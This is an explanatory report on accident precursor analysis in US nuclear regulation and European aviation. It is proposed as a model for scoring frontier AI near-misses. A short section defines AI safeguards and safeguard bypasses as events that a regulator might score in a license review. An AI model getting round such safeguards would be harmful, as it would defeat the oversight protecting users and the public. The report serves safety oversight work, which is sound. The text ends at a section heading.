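# Accident precursor analysis as a way to score frontier AI near-misses

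## Accident precursors and the case for scoring events that did no harm

Accident precursor analysis is a way of rating an event that did little or no harm by how close it came to a disaster. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear power plants, began applying it to reactors in 1979. Its analysts estimate the probability that an event would have gone on to damage the reactor's core. European aviation authorities use their own version, which weighs the barriers left between an event and a crash. It is an open question whether regulators could rate AI events in a similar way and rely on the ratings when deciding if a developer keeps its license.

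### One kind of valve at two plants

On 24 September 1977 the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio was still going through its startup tests and running at 9 percent of full power. At 9:34 p.m. a false signal in a control system cut off the water supply to one of the plant's two steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor. Pressure in the reactor's cooling system rose, and a relief valve opened to reduce it. Because a relay was missing from its control circuit, the valve opened and shut nine times, then stayed open on the tenth opening and let reactor cooling water escape.

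The operators shut the reactor down within two minutes, but they did not see the leak. The control room indicator relied on the electrical signal to the valve and wrongly showed the valve closed. Emergency pumps started automatically about three minutes in and began to inject water. About three minutes after that, the operators switched them off because the water level had climbed back above where it started in the pressurizer, the tank that regulates pressure in the cooling system. The plant's emergency procedure called for throttling the pumps to hold that level. Soon afterward, water elsewhere in the system began to boil, and the steam pushed the pressurizer's level off the top of the scale even though the system as a whole was losing water. An operator realized that the valve was open only after about 21 minutes, and then closed the block valve, a second valve in line with it.

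The NRC's *Current Events* (1977), a bulletin for the industry, described the event under the heading of valve malfunctions and concluded that the public had faced no threat.

Eighteen months later, on 28 March 1979, the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania, another Babcock & Wilcox plant. The emergency pumps started, but the operators, like those at Davis-Besse, misread the high pressurizer level and cut the pumps back. The reactor had been running near full power, and the valve stayed open for more than two hours. The core was severely damaged. The fuel at Davis-Besse had produced only the equivalent of about one day at full power, so it gave off little heat after shutdown, and the operators had time to correct their mistake.

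Some people had understood part of the warning. A letter from Denton (1980), then head of reactor regulation at the NRC, reproduces a draft chapter on precursors from the official inquiry into the accident. Two Babcock & Wilcox engineers, Joseph Kelly and Bert Dunn, had urged their managers to revise the guidance on when operators may stop the emergency pumps. Both mistakenly believed that the new guidance had gone out to the plants. An NRC inspector at Davis-Besse worried that the operators had relied entirely on the pressurizer level, but he did not say so because his work centered on physical faults in the plant. He also thought it unreasonable to expect the event to recur elsewhere, since no other plant had the control system that had triggered it.

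In an even earlier case, in August 1974, a relief valve stuck open at a Westinghouse-designed reactor running at full power in Beznau, Switzerland. The operators closed the block valve within two or three minutes. According to the inquiry chapter that Denton enclosed, nobody submitted the report on the event to the American authorities at the time because the plant had responded as expected.

### Why harm is a poor guide to danger

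Regulators of rare disasters study events like these partly because they have so few disasters to study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) pointed out in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that no commercial reactor had yet melted its core, and that this fact could give at best an upper bound on the probability of a meltdown. They counted about 300 reactor-years of commercial experience with the largest reactors (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year). If the true chance of a meltdown were 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, there would still be a 74 percent chance of seeing none in 300 reactor-years. If it were 1 in 100,000, the chance of seeing none would be 99.7 percent. A clean record is therefore weak evidence about which rate is right, even though one is a hundred times the other.

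Lesser events are far more common. For the first report of the NRC's precursor program, *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents*, Minarick and Kukielka (1982) screened about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979. They identified 169 precursors and ranked 52 of them as significant. Only one of the 52, Three Mile Island, had ended in severe core damage.

A count of injuries or releases would also miss enormous differences between these events. In December 1977 operators at Davis-Besse tested the plant's two emergency feedwater pumps and found that they could control neither, though the plant did not need the pumps that day. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) lists a core damage probability of 3 in 100 for that discovery, compared with 1 in 1,000 for the stuck valve three months earlier. It lists 4 in 10 for a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry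 plant in Alabama, which an engineer started while using a candle to look for air leaks. The stuck valve's probability is exactly the NRC's threshold for a "significant" precursor, so its score does not set it apart, even though the event foreshadowed Three Mile Island.

An event without harm shows that a plant can survive a failure, but it also matters which defense prevented the harm. At Davis-Besse, the leak stopped because an operator put the clues together after 21 minutes, on a night when the reactor was making little heat. The 1977 bulletin more or less treated the event as a sign that the defenses worked, stating that the plant had functioned as designed apart from the malfunctions.

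### The vocabulary, and a small calculation

An analyst measuring how close an event came to an accident must first define that accident, called the *end state*. The NRC uses core damage. An *initiating event* is a disturbance that starts a possible accident sequence, such as a loss of outside power or the false signal at Davis-Besse. A *barrier* is anything that can stop the sequence before the end state, whether equipment, a procedure, a person or an outside circumstance. At Davis-Besse, the emergency pumps and the operator who closed the block valve were both barriers, and the low power level also helped.

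An *accident precursor* is an event or condition that removes some of what stands between normal operation and a defined accident. A *near-miss* is an event that could have led to serious harm but did not. The stuck valve was both. The feedwater pumps that failed their test were a precursor but hardly a near-miss, because nothing had happened that required them.

An *event tree* is a diagram that follows an initiating event through each barrier's success or failure, with a probability at each branch. The program's sheet on the 1977 event, the NRC's *Half-trip of SFRCS Causes RCS Pressure Rise at Davis-Besse 1*, contains two event trees. One traces what happened that night. The other starts from a small leak of cooling water and branches on whether the reactor shuts down, whether the steam generators still remove heat, and whether the emergency pumps can inject water and later recirculate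 it.

A much smaller tree can show the arithmetic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a relief valve has stuck open at a plant with two barriers. A backup pump fails 1 time in 100 when needed. If the pump fails, an operator can still prevent the accident by closing the block valve, but fails to do so 1 time in 20.

| Backup pump | Operator | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | 0.99 | Safe |
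| Fails | Closes the valve | 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0095 | Safe |
| Fails | Does not close it | 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005 | Accident |

The last row gives a *conditional probability*, the chance of one thing given that another has happened. If a valve sticks, the chance of the accident is 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000. This figure doesn't depend on how often valves stick, because the calculation assumes one already has.

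Now suppose the pump was also broken that day, but the operator closed the valve in time and there was still no harm. The analyst treats the broken pump as a fact, so its failure probability changes from 0.01 to 1, and the chance of the accident rises a hundredfold to 0.05, or 1 in 20. The operator's success does not reduce this figure to zero, because the analyst is estimating how often the same situation would end badly.

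### How the NRC came to do this

Event trees entered reactor regulation through the Reactor Safety Study, which the NRC published in 1975 after three years of work. A 1957 government study had estimated how bad a large reactor accident could be, but experts at the time thought its probability could not be estimated. The Reactor Safety Study calculated both the severity and the probability. It drew heavy criticism, and after Congressman Morris Udall wrote about his misgivings, the NRC set up a review group led by Harold Lewis in July 1977.

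The Lewis Committee found the event-tree method sound but the study poorly executed. It could not tell whether the study's figure for core melt was too high or too low, only that the margins of error were too narrow. Some members had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up." The committee therefore advised the NRC to use the same kind of analysis, with peer review, on potentially significant accident sequences and on precursors as they occurred. It also complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect the importance of small leaks and human error, both of which the 1975 study had flagged. The committee delivered its report in September 1978, about six months before a small leak and human error wrecked a reactor at Three Mile Island.

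Work on the precursor study began on 15 June 1979 at the Nuclear Safety Information Center. Mitchell Rogovin's inquiry into the accident reported in January 1980 and called for both the industry and the NRC to evaluate operating experience systematically. The NRC presents its program as a response to both reports, though work on it began half a year before the second one appeared.

The first results were controversial, especially an estimate of how often American reactors would suffer severe core damage. In *Interim Research Information Letter 136 for the Accident Sequence Precursor Program*, Minogue (1983), who directed the NRC's research office, considered the method most reliable for identifying which events were more likely than others to lead to severe core damage. Minogue considered it least reliable for estimating the overall frequency of such damage, because each further step along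 an event tree rests more on calculation and less on observation. Errors that push all the scores up or down together matter less for ranking events than for deciding which ones exceed a fixed threshold above which a regulator must act.

### The question for frontier AI

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. A safeguard is a measure meant to prevent dangerous use or behavior of the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers, or limiting the computer systems it can reach. A safeguard bypass is an event in which a safeguard fails to stop what it should. Like a stuck valve, a bypass may do no harm because another barrier held or because of luck.

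A license review is a regulator's formal reconsideration of whether a developer may keep its permission to train or deploy a model, and on what conditions. In the United States, such licenses exist only in proposals for frontier AI. A nuclear analyst starts with an agreed end state, drawings of the plant and long records of how often pumps and valves fail. An AI analyst would need substitutes for these to score a no-harm event well enough to justify a license review. No regulator is known to score AI events this way, so any AI score is for now an illustration.

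It also matters whether a score measures harm done, closeness to harm or the operator's fault. These are easy to confuse, but reactor history has cases where they differ. A staff analysis for the President's Commission on Three Mile Island, which Denton also enclosed, counted two deaths and eight injuries in power plant accidents where the nuclear reaction played no part. Those accidents did grave harm, but the casualties don't measure how near a core came to damage. In January 1977 an operator at the Fort Calhoun plant in Nebraska departed from a test procedure, left a valve open and pumped some 3,300 gallons of water into the containment building. The operator was plainly at fault, but the reactor never stopped running. In 1979, during Hurricane David, a cable fell across transformer lines at the St. Lucie plant in Florida and cut off outside power, after which a backup generator failed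 to start. The NRC puts that event at 3 in 1,000, though weather caused much of it.

The NRC uses separate programs to assess how close an event came to an accident and how much risk a plant owner's lapses created. Its precursor analysts count everything that was broken or out of service, including equipment down for planned maintenance, whether or not anyone was to blame. The Significance Determination Process rates the risk from the owner's lapses, one at a time. An AI regulator that scored events based only on closeness to an accident would have to accept that a careful developer could sometimes score badly. That is easier to defend if the regulator uses the review to set conditions for continuing rather than to punish developers.

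The nuclear precedent also poses a problem for using scores to trigger license reviews. When the NRC's commissioners moved the precursor program to the research office in 1998, they directed that such assessment of events "remain independent of licensing functions." A score that triggers a review would link assessment to licensing and give developers a reason to contest every probability in the tree.

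## How the NRC computes an event's probability of core damage

The NRC's Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) program starts with licensee event reports, which federal rules require a plant's owner, the licensee, to file with the NRC after certain failures and unplanned shutdowns. Analysts pick out the few reports that might matter, adjust a computer model of the plant to match what went wrong, and calculate how likely core damage was.

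### Which events reach an analyst

Idaho National Laboratory, an NRC contractor, reads the reports first. In recent years its reviewers have checked 100 to 200 of them a year against a list of criteria. They keep a report if the reactor shut down unexpectedly and something complicated the shutdown, such as control rods failing to insert. They also keep it if the event could itself start an accident, as a leak of cooling water could, or if a safety system such as an emergency generator could no longer work. They can add any other event that, in their experience, might have led to core damage. According to the NRC, about 85 percent of the reports meet none of the criteria and are dropped.

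An NRC analyst then looks more closely at the remaining events, and can often dismiss one with a rough calculation that uses pessimistic assumptions. For example, if the risk is small even assuming that a damaged pump had failed completely, for as long as it could have, the analyst doesn't need to find out how damaged it was.

The NRC screens out some events without any calculation, as the case notes in its *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) show. In November 2023, a routine check at the Dresden plant in Illinois found air in the piping of an emergency cooling system. A contractor later worked out that the system would have run anyway, so the plant had lost no safety function. A month later, at the Hatch plant in Georgia, electronic noise from a failed circuit card closed a steam valve and disabled the same kind of system for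 about four hours. The plant's operating rules allow 14 days for such a repair, and the analyst considered the risk low without calculating it.

Precursor analysts can use the NRC inspection program's rating of a plant owner's lapse, but only if that lapse explains everything that was broken. If inspectors found no lapse, or if unrelated equipment was out of service at the same time, the analysts do their own calculation. They also normally do their own calculation after a sudden reactor shutdown.

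### CCDP and ΔCDP

When an event includes an initiating event, the analysts calculate a *conditional core damage probability* (CCDP), as in the stuck-valve example. They assign a probability of 1 to whatever went wrong and keep the modeled failure probability for every other barrier, even if it worked during the event.

Often there is no initiating event. For example, a crew might test a generator, find that it doesn't work, and establish that it could not have run for the past month. In these cases, the analysts calculate the increase in core damage probability (ΔCDP) over the *exposure period*, which is the time when the equipment was failed or degraded. This period usually begins well before anyone notices the fault.

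In its simplest form, with one kind of initiating event, the second measure is:

ΔCDP = (chance of the initiating event during the exposure period) × (CCDP with the equipment failed − CCDP with the equipment in its normal state)

A full plant model sums this quantity over every kind of initiating event it contains. If a reactor shut down suddenly while some of its equipment was already degraded, analysts calculate both measures and report the higher one.

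### A worked example

Suppose a storm cuts a plant off from outside power. The plant has two emergency generators, and either one can run the cooling equipment. If both fail, a backup pump can still cool the core. If the pump fails too, the core is damaged unless workers restore outside power in time. In this invented example, each generator fails 1 time in 20 (0.05), the pump fails 1 time in 10 (0.1), and workers fail to restore power in time in 1 case out of 5 (0.2).

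On the day of the storm generator A fails to start. Generator B starts normally and nothing else happens.

| Situation | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| CCDP: power lost, generator A failed | 1 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.001 (1 in 1,000) |
| CCDP: power lost, neither generator already failed | 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.1 × 0.2 | 0.00005 (1 in 20,000) |
| ΔCDP: generator A out for 30 days, no power loss | 0.03 × 30/365 × (0.001 − 0.00005) | about 0.0000023 (2.3 in a million) |

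The event's conditional core damage probability (CCDP) stays at 0.001 even though generator B worked. The loss of generator A makes the CCDP 20 times what it would be in the same storm if neither generator had already failed.

The last row describes a month without a storm, in which generator A is out for 30 days and the plant never loses outside power. If plants of this kind lose outside power 0.03 times a year, the chance of a loss in those 30 days is about 0.0025. Multiplying that chance by the risk the missing generator would add in such a loss gives a ΔCDP of about 2.3 in a million.

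So the same broken generator scores more than 400 times higher if a storm arrives. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, and anyone comparing plants by their scores should know how much the weather contributes. The ΔCDP also grows in proportion to how long the generator is broken. In this example, it passes one in a million, the NRC's threshold for a precursor, on the 13th day.

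A case at the Watts Bar plant in Tennessee shows how much an event's duration matters. In May 2024, one of the reactor's two trains (duplicate sets of equipment) for low-pressure emergency injection was down for maintenance when an operator closed a valve by mistake and disabled the other. The operator reopened the valve four minutes later. The inspection program rated the lapse as having very low safety significance, and the precursor analysts accepted that result.

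The invented example leaves out shared causes of failure. It sets generator B's chance of failing at 1 in 20 whatever happened to A, but the two generators may share a design, a fuel supply and a maintenance crew. If there is a 1-in-10 chance that whatever stopped A has also disabled B, B's chance of failing rises from 0.05 to 0.145, and the CCDP nearly triples to 0.0029. Multiplying separate failure rates together can therefore make a plant with many backups look much safer than it is. The NRC uses its precursor analyses partly to improve how its plant models treat shared causes.

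### What a full analysis involves

A real calculation uses the same logic as the example but has far more branches. The NRC has a risk model for each plant, called a standardized plant analysis risk (SPAR) model. This is a form of *probabilistic risk assessment* (PRA), which combines event trees with failure data to estimate how likely accidents are. Each branch of an event tree has a fault tree beneath it, a diagram that traces a system's failure back to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

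The analyst first reconstructs the event and checks whether the plant's model can represent it, often adding detail about a particular pump or procedure. The first estimate assumes that the crew does not recover from the most important failures. The analyst then considers whether the crew could have repaired the broken part in time or restored the lost function in a way the model doesn't include. The analyst also reviews the sequences that contribute most to the result and, if they reveal errors or gaps in the model, changes it and runs it again.

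Some inputs require judgment. When Hurricane David cut off outside power at St. Lucie in 1979, the reactor was already shut down and cold. The analysts assumed a 75 percent chance that the power loss could have happened with the reactor running, and the event's score depends partly on that assumption. An analyst who took the shutdown as given would have scored a different situation. Where they can, analysts run sensitivity tests to see how much such choices matter, changing an uncertain assumption and recalculating the score.

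The models also omit some hazards. When crews find broken equipment, its importance depends partly on the hazards that might have struck while it was out of service. The NRC finished adding earthquakes to all its plant models in December 2017, and by 2020 it had added high winds. Most of the models still lack fires and floods that start inside the plant, even though the Browns Ferry fire is at the top of the program's list of significant precursors. The analyst has to judge the effect of these fires and floods from other studies, some of them from the mid-1990s.

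A second analyst and the head of the branch review every evaluation, including those that dismiss the event. Managers of the risk analysis division also review any event that scores high enough to count as a precursor. The licensee then has 30 days to comment. Before 2024 the NRC sent out an analysis for comment only if the score was 1 in 10,000 or higher, but it now sends every preliminary precursor analysis. The licensee has access to the NRC's model of its plant and can rerun the calculation.

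Owners have an interest in a lower score, and the NRC requires evidence before granting one. Suppose a reactor shuts down suddenly and one train of its auxiliary feedwater system is unavailable. The owner replies that a standby system could have supplied the water. The NRC will count the standby system only if procedures for using it existed at the time, operators had trained on it, and earlier studies had found that there would be enough time to use it. The owner must also document the system's design and show that using it would not have interfered with other recovery work. The NRC does not count equipment installed after the event.

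Once the analysis is final, the NRC publishes it and sends it to the licensee. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor (ASP) Program* web page links to a public dashboard that covers every precursor since the program began.

### Failures that overlap

Two faults can be dangerous together even if each is tolerable alone. The NRC uses the term *windowed event* for a period when two or more pieces of equipment were out of action at once, whatever the reason for each.

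In the invented plant, even a short overlap between outages can account for most of the score. Generator A is again out for 30 days, but this time a crew takes generator B apart for planned maintenance on five of them. During those five days, only the pump and the restoration of outside power could prevent core damage after a power loss, so the CCDP for a power loss would be 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02. The five days contribute about 8.2 in a million to the ΔCDP, and the other 25 contribute about 2. The crew may have done nothing wrong, but the total is roughly 10 in a million, more than four times the score without the overlap.

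Analysts can also discover an overlap after the event. In one of the NRC's examples, a reactor shuts down suddenly, everything works, and a backup cooling system isn't needed. Twenty days later the backup system fails a test, and engineers conclude that it would also have failed on the day of the shutdown. The analysts then treat it as unavailable during the shutdown, even though the operators had good reason to think it was ready.

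The plant model already includes an allowance for planned maintenance, so analysts don't always need to model a maintenance outage separately. The NRC's standard figure is a 1.48 percent chance that an emergency generator is out for maintenance or testing at any given moment, or about 32 hours over three months. If one generator was broken for three months and the other was down for maintenance for 15 hours of that time, the allowance covers the overlap. But if one was broken for 15 days and the other was down for seven of them, the allowance is only about five hours, and the overlap needs its own calculation. (The NRC's worked version gets 2.5 hours because it multiplies by seven days instead of 15, but the conclusion is the same.) When analysts model the overlap separately, as they always do when there has been an initiating event, they switch off the allowance to avoid counting the maintenance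 twice.

Analysts will miss some overlaps. They search a plant's other reports going back at most one year before the event. If a later report reveals an overlap, they don't reopen the finished analysis, though they will look for the overlap if the later event itself passes screening. Licensees also don't usually have to report the failure of a single train in a system with several. The analysts partly make up for this by reading inspection reports and talking to the NRC's regional risk specialists.

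### What counts as a precursor

The NRC counts an event as a precursor if its CCDP or ΔCDP is at least 1 in 1,000,000. It classes precursors from 1 in 10,000 up to 1 in 1,000 as "important", and those of 1 in 1,000 or more as "significant". It reports significant precursors to Congress.

Since 1988, the NRC has used a different threshold for initiating events to keep uncomplicated *trips*, sudden shutdowns in which the reactor loses no safety equipment, off the list. Analysts calculate the plant's CCDP for a permanent loss of its main feedwater, which supplies the steam generators, and for a permanent loss of its condenser, which removes heat by turning used steam back into water. If the larger figure is above one in a million, an initiating event at that plant must have a CCDP higher than that figure to count as a precursor.

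The exception also covers shutdowns with complications. On 21 March 2024, a main transformer failed and caught fire at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, and the reactor tripped. The fire badly damaged a second transformer, which cut off outside power to one of the plant's safety-related electrical buses, and an emergency generator took over. The feedwater control valves switched to manual and let in too much water. This cooled the reactor system and lowered its pressure enough to trigger the emergency injection signal, but the pressure recovered before any emergency water went in. The plant's fire brigade put out the fire in 41 minutes.

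The analyst calculated a CCDP of 6 in a million. This was below Waterford's threshold of 18 in a million, so the fire was not a precursor. Four months later, the South Texas Unit 1 reactor lost outside power and tripped. That event counted as a precursor despite its lower score of 4 in a million, because thresholds differ from plant to plant. The number of precursors therefore depends partly on these differences.

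### The results for 2024 and the decade before it

In 2024 licensees submitted 165 event reports. Screening removed 141, and analysts reviewed the other 24 and dismissed 16. The remaining eight reports produced nine precursors, because a generator failure at Susquehanna in Pennsylvania counted once for each of the plant's two reactors. The tenth precursor, a generator failure at Waterford in October, was identified through an inspection finding; the plant had filed no event report for it.

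| Plant | What went wrong | Exposure period | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catawba 2 | Fan control failed in a generator room | 274 days | White |
| Browns Ferry 2 | Disc ruptured in an emergency cooling system | 92 days | White |
| Susquehanna 1 and 2 | Part failed in an emergency generator | 96 days | White (each) |
| North Anna 2 | Emergency generator failed a test | 93 days | White |
| FitzPatrick | Emergency generator leaked oil | 195 days | White |
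| South Texas 2 | Reactor tripped and two of three generators started | None (initiating event) | White |
| South Texas 1 | Outside power failed and the reactor tripped | None (initiating event) | 4 in a million |
| Waterford | Emergency generator failed a 24-hour test | 94 days | Above Green (preliminary) |
| South Texas 1 | Relief valve on the pressurizer was inoperable | 1 year | 3 in a million (preliminary) |

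Only two of the ten events have their own score. The other eight have a color rating from the inspection program, where "White" means a risk between one and ten in a million and "Green" means anything lower. Reusing these ratings saves the NRC from doing the same work twice, but it makes the official result less precise. For example, the table does not show whether the fault at Catawba was worse than the one at FitzPatrick.

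Six of the ten involved emergency generators or the equipment that supports them, so the invented example is fairly typical. Every piece of failed equipment in the table had been unable to function for about three months or longer.

The basis for a score can also change after publication. The NRC's report for 2023 listed a generator failure at the Sequoyah plant in Tennessee as two precursors, one for each reactor, based on a preliminary inspection finding. After further review, the NRC decided that the failure did not result from any lapse by the owner. The inspection program therefore produced no final risk estimate, and the precursor analysts made their own. Both precursors stayed on the list because the analysts estimated the risk at 10 in a million for one reactor and 5 in a million for the other.

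From 2015 to 2024 the program identified 74 precursors, the fewest of any ten-year period in its history. Two of them, both losses of outside power, reached the "important" level of 1 in 10,000. Those two account for about 65 percent of the total risk from all 74, so on average each carried nearly 70 times as much risk as each of the other 72.

The NRC tracks this total with its *ASP index*, which gives the average risk per plant from precursors each year. When equipment was out of service for a long time, the index spreads the risk over the whole period rather than assigning it all to the date of discovery. The index showed no statistically significant trend over the decade. But when two events make up most of the total, one more or one fewer such event would have changed the result considerably.

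The NRC found no statistically significant increase in any group of precursors, and takes this as a sign that the industry's safety efforts and its own oversight are working. With about seven precursors a year, though, a real change in either direction could go undetected. Precursors involving failed emergency generators reached 16 in the three years to 2024, which tied the program's record for a three-year period, but the trend was still not statistically significant. In its general description of the program, the NRC is more cautious and calls the data only one input to a judgment about safety.

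These figures run through 2024. The NRC released the next edition, *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report*, on 16 June 2026.

### Changes at the NRC since 2025

The NRC has been revising its oversight of reactors under a 2024 law and a 2025 executive order. The order directs the agency to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks," according to the NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*. The precursor program has continued during these revisions, and the research office that runs it will remain separate under the reorganization plan in the NRC's *Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research*. The office is to give priority to research that contributes to important licensing and oversight work.

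The reforms are more likely to affect what information reaches the analysts. In February 2026, the agency's staff recommended changes that could cut the hours of routine direct inspection at American plants by 38 percent (Nuclear News, *NRC staff proposes ROP, security inspection overhauls*, 2026). A month later, the agency announced it had adopted a "leaner, more risk-focused" oversight process (NRC, *News Releases*, 2026). In September, it proposed a broad overhaul of its licensing and oversight rules that would apply to both existing and new plants (Hale, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*, 2026).

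Eight of the ten precursors in 2024 came from inspection findings, as did about half of those in the decade. If inspectors spend less time at the plants, they may find fewer faults, and the count of precursors could fall with no improvement in safety. A falling count after 2026 will be hard to interpret without data on inspectors' hours.

### What the calculation takes for granted

Scoring events this way requires agreement on which accident to measure against. In 2024, inspectors gave a White rating to a security lapse at the Millstone plant in Connecticut. The precursor analysts left it out because it did not raise the risk of core damage. The lapse may have been serious, but the analysts can score an event only by how much it raises that risk.

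The analysts also need a plant model tested against experience. The NRC's models took decades to reach their present form. Until 1992 the program relied on simplified calculations, which may have exaggerated the severity of some events. Sattison (2004) noted in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment* that the program matured along with the models and tools it depends on. Each full analysis partly tests the model, since a real event can reveal a connection between systems that the model omits. Licensees, who have their own risk models, can point out further mistakes.

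The model's probabilities come partly from failures of pumps, valves and generators, which happen often enough to count, while core damage is too rare. A generator that a crew tests every month provides 12 trials a year, even if the plant never needs it in an emergency. The reports that supply the events to score also supply some of the data for scoring them, because Idaho National Laboratory uses them in its studies of how often initiating events occur and how reliably safety systems work.

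Finally, the reports are compulsory. If owners could choose which failures to disclose, they would choose according to their own interests, and the failure rates that analysts calculated would probably be too low. Some failures still go unreported despite the legal duty, such as the generator failure at Waterford, which the NRC learned about through its inspectors.

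## How European aviation scores the barriers left before an accident

The NRC can calculate a probability because it has a risk model of every plant. European aviation authorities receive reports about airliners, helicopters, runways, baggage vehicles and control towers, and building comparable models for all of them would be an enormous job. Their method, the European Risk Classification Scheme (ERCS), doesn't need such models. An assessor names the accident that an event could have become, then adds up fixed points for the barriers that could still have prevented it.

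*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) requires assessors to rate an event's risk "and not its actual outcome." They determine the worst likely accident the event might have led to and how close the event came to causing it. Since 1 January 2023, national aviation authorities and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) have had to classify event reports this way. Airlines, airports and other organizations may still choose their own method.

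The traditional labels for aviation events can mislead about risk. *A New Way to Measure* (Werfelman, 2018) reports an example from EASA, in which a near-collision between two aircraft in flight is labeled a "serious incident," while a ground vehicle hitting and badly damaging an aircraft is labeled an "accident." EASA considers the near-collision riskier.

### From accident type to severity letter

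The assessor first picks the type of accident the event could have escalated into. There are ten types: a mid-air collision, a loss of control (an "aircraft upset"), a collision on a runway, an aircraft running off the runway, a fire or pressurization failure, damage on the ground, a collision with an obstacle, a collision with terrain, other injuries, and a security breach.

The assessor then estimates how many people could have died. In EASA's *The common European risk classification scheme*, the top category, more than 100 possible deaths, covers any large certified aircraft with more than 100 potential passengers, cargo aircraft of equivalent size, and an aircraft of any type in a heavily populated area. The category depends on the aircraft's size, so a half-empty airliner should count the same as a full one.

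The accident type and possible deaths together determine a severity letter. The last column shows the number the scheme assigns if the accident happens.

| Letter | Worst likely accident | Value if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| X | More than 100 deaths | 1,000,000 |
| S | 20 to 100 deaths | 500,000 |
| M | 2 to 19 deaths | 100,000 |
| I | One death | 10,000 |
| E | Injuries or minor damage, no deaths | 1,000 |
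| A | No likelihood of an accident | 0 |

The regulation is somewhat unclear about how pessimistic the assessor should be. Its main text specifies the worst likely outcome, while its annex specifies the most likely type of accident. After a conflict on a runway, one assessor might imagine a high-speed collision and another an excursion after hard braking. For a large airliner, choosing the excursion would change the letter from X to S, because excursions can't score higher than S. That only halves the value, so the choice matters much less than the later judgments about barriers.

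### The eight barriers and their weights

The scheme puts eight barriers in a fixed order, from the aircraft's design to the last thing that could prevent or limit the harm.

| Barrier | What it covers | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Design | Aircraft, equipment and infrastructure, including maintenance | 5 |
| 2. Tactical planning | Planning before the flight or other activity | 2 |
| 3. Regulations, procedures, processes | Rules that are clear, available and followed | 3 |
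| 4. Situational awareness and action | People who notice the hazard and act in time | 2 |
| 5. Warning systems | Alarms that work and that people obey | 3 |
| 6. Late recovery | An escape from a situation that is already nearly an accident | 1 |
| 7. Protections | Anything else that limits the harm, including luck | 1 |
| 8. Low-energy occurrence | The same as protections, but only for ground damage, excursions and injuries | 1 |

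The regulation calls luck "providence." In *European Risk Classification Sheme*, Pelchen-Medwed (2023) told accident investigators that a serious incident may have only one barrier left, and that this barrier is sometimes luck.

The assessor decides which barrier stopped the event from becoming an accident. Barriers earlier in the list score zero because they did not stop it. The stopping barrier scores its full weight, and so does each later barrier unless it had failed or did not apply.

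When the assessor doesn't know whether a later barrier remained, the scheme allows them to assume either that it did or that it had failed. An assumption counts as much as a known fact, so two events can have the same score even if one score is based on a full investigation and the other mostly on guesswork.

The points add up to between 0 and 18, and the assessor converts this sum to a score from 0 to 9. A sum of 1 or 2 gives a score of 1, 3 or 4 gives 2, and so on up to 17 or 18, which gives 9. A low score means the event came close to an accident, and a score of 0 means no barriers were left and the accident happened.

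### A conflict on a runway

Suppose a 180-seat airliner is accelerating for takeoff when another aircraft taxis onto the runway ahead of it. The worst likely accident is a runway collision with more than 100 deaths, so the letter is X. The low-energy barrier doesn't apply to this type of accident.

In one version of this invented event, nobody notices the conflict until the last moment, when the pilots brake hard and stop short. Late recovery stops the event (1 point) and only protections remain (1 point). The sum of 2 gives a score of 1. The event is an X1, with a value of 100,000.

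In another version, the controller sees the second aircraft moving and cancels the takeoff early. Situational awareness stops the event (2 points), and the warning system (3), late recovery (1) and protections (1) are still available. The points add up to 7, which gives a score of 4, so the event is an X4, with a value of 100.

The same calculation is possible for each barrier that might have stopped the conflict, if all the later ones were intact:

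| Barrier that stopped it | Sum | Score | Color | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 17 | X9 | Green | 0.001 |
| Tactical planning | 12 | X6 | Green | 1 |
| Procedures | 10 | X5 | Green | 10 |
| Situational awareness | 7 | X4 | Yellow | 100 |
| Warning systems | 5 | X3 | Yellow | 1,000 |
| Late recovery | 2 | X1 | Red | 100,000 |
| Protections | 1 | X1 | Red | 100,000 |

The colors are optional and help authorities decide how urgently to act. Red events have values of 5,000 or more, yellow events range from 50 to 1,000, and green events have values of 10 or less.

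The last two rows of the table have the same score. The event is an X1 whether the pilots brake in time or the aircraft miss by luck without either crew seeing the other. The scheme groups the sums in pairs, so it can't distinguish a skilled escape from a lucky one here, where the difference seems most important.

A barrier that played no part in the event can also change the result. Suppose the controller cancels the takeoff early, as before, but the airport's runway warning system is out of service. The sum falls from 7 to 4, and the event becomes an X2, which is red and has a value of 10,000. The higher score makes sense because less was left to catch a mistake by the controller. But if the assessor only assumes that a working warning system would have caught the mistake, that assumption alone lowers the value by a factor of 100.

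### What the numerical values do

Analysts can add up the values for many events. Each step in the score changes the value tenfold, so one X1 counts as much as 1,000 X4s. As with the NRC's precursors, a few events can make up most of a total.

They also reverse the ranking in EASA's example. Suppose the near-collision between two airliners was an X1, with a value of 100,000. The ground vehicle caused an actual accident, so that event's score is 0. If nobody could have died, the regulation's table makes it an E0, with a value of 1,000. The regulation's definition of the letter I also mentions substantial damage, so the accident could instead be an I0, with a value of 10,000. Either way, the near-collision ranks well above the accident, even though it caused no harm.

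EASA had begun applying the scheme to past events before the regulation existed. According to Werfelman, EASA classified 103 accidents and serious incidents involving airlines in 2017 as higher risk, more than in any other year from 2013 to 2017. The total, including lower-risk events, fell from 125 in 2016 to 114 in 2017, so a simple count would have missed the rise in higher-risk events. EASA also summed the scores by type of accident for airlines and business jets, and found the most risk in runway excursions and aircraft upsets.

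### What supports the weights

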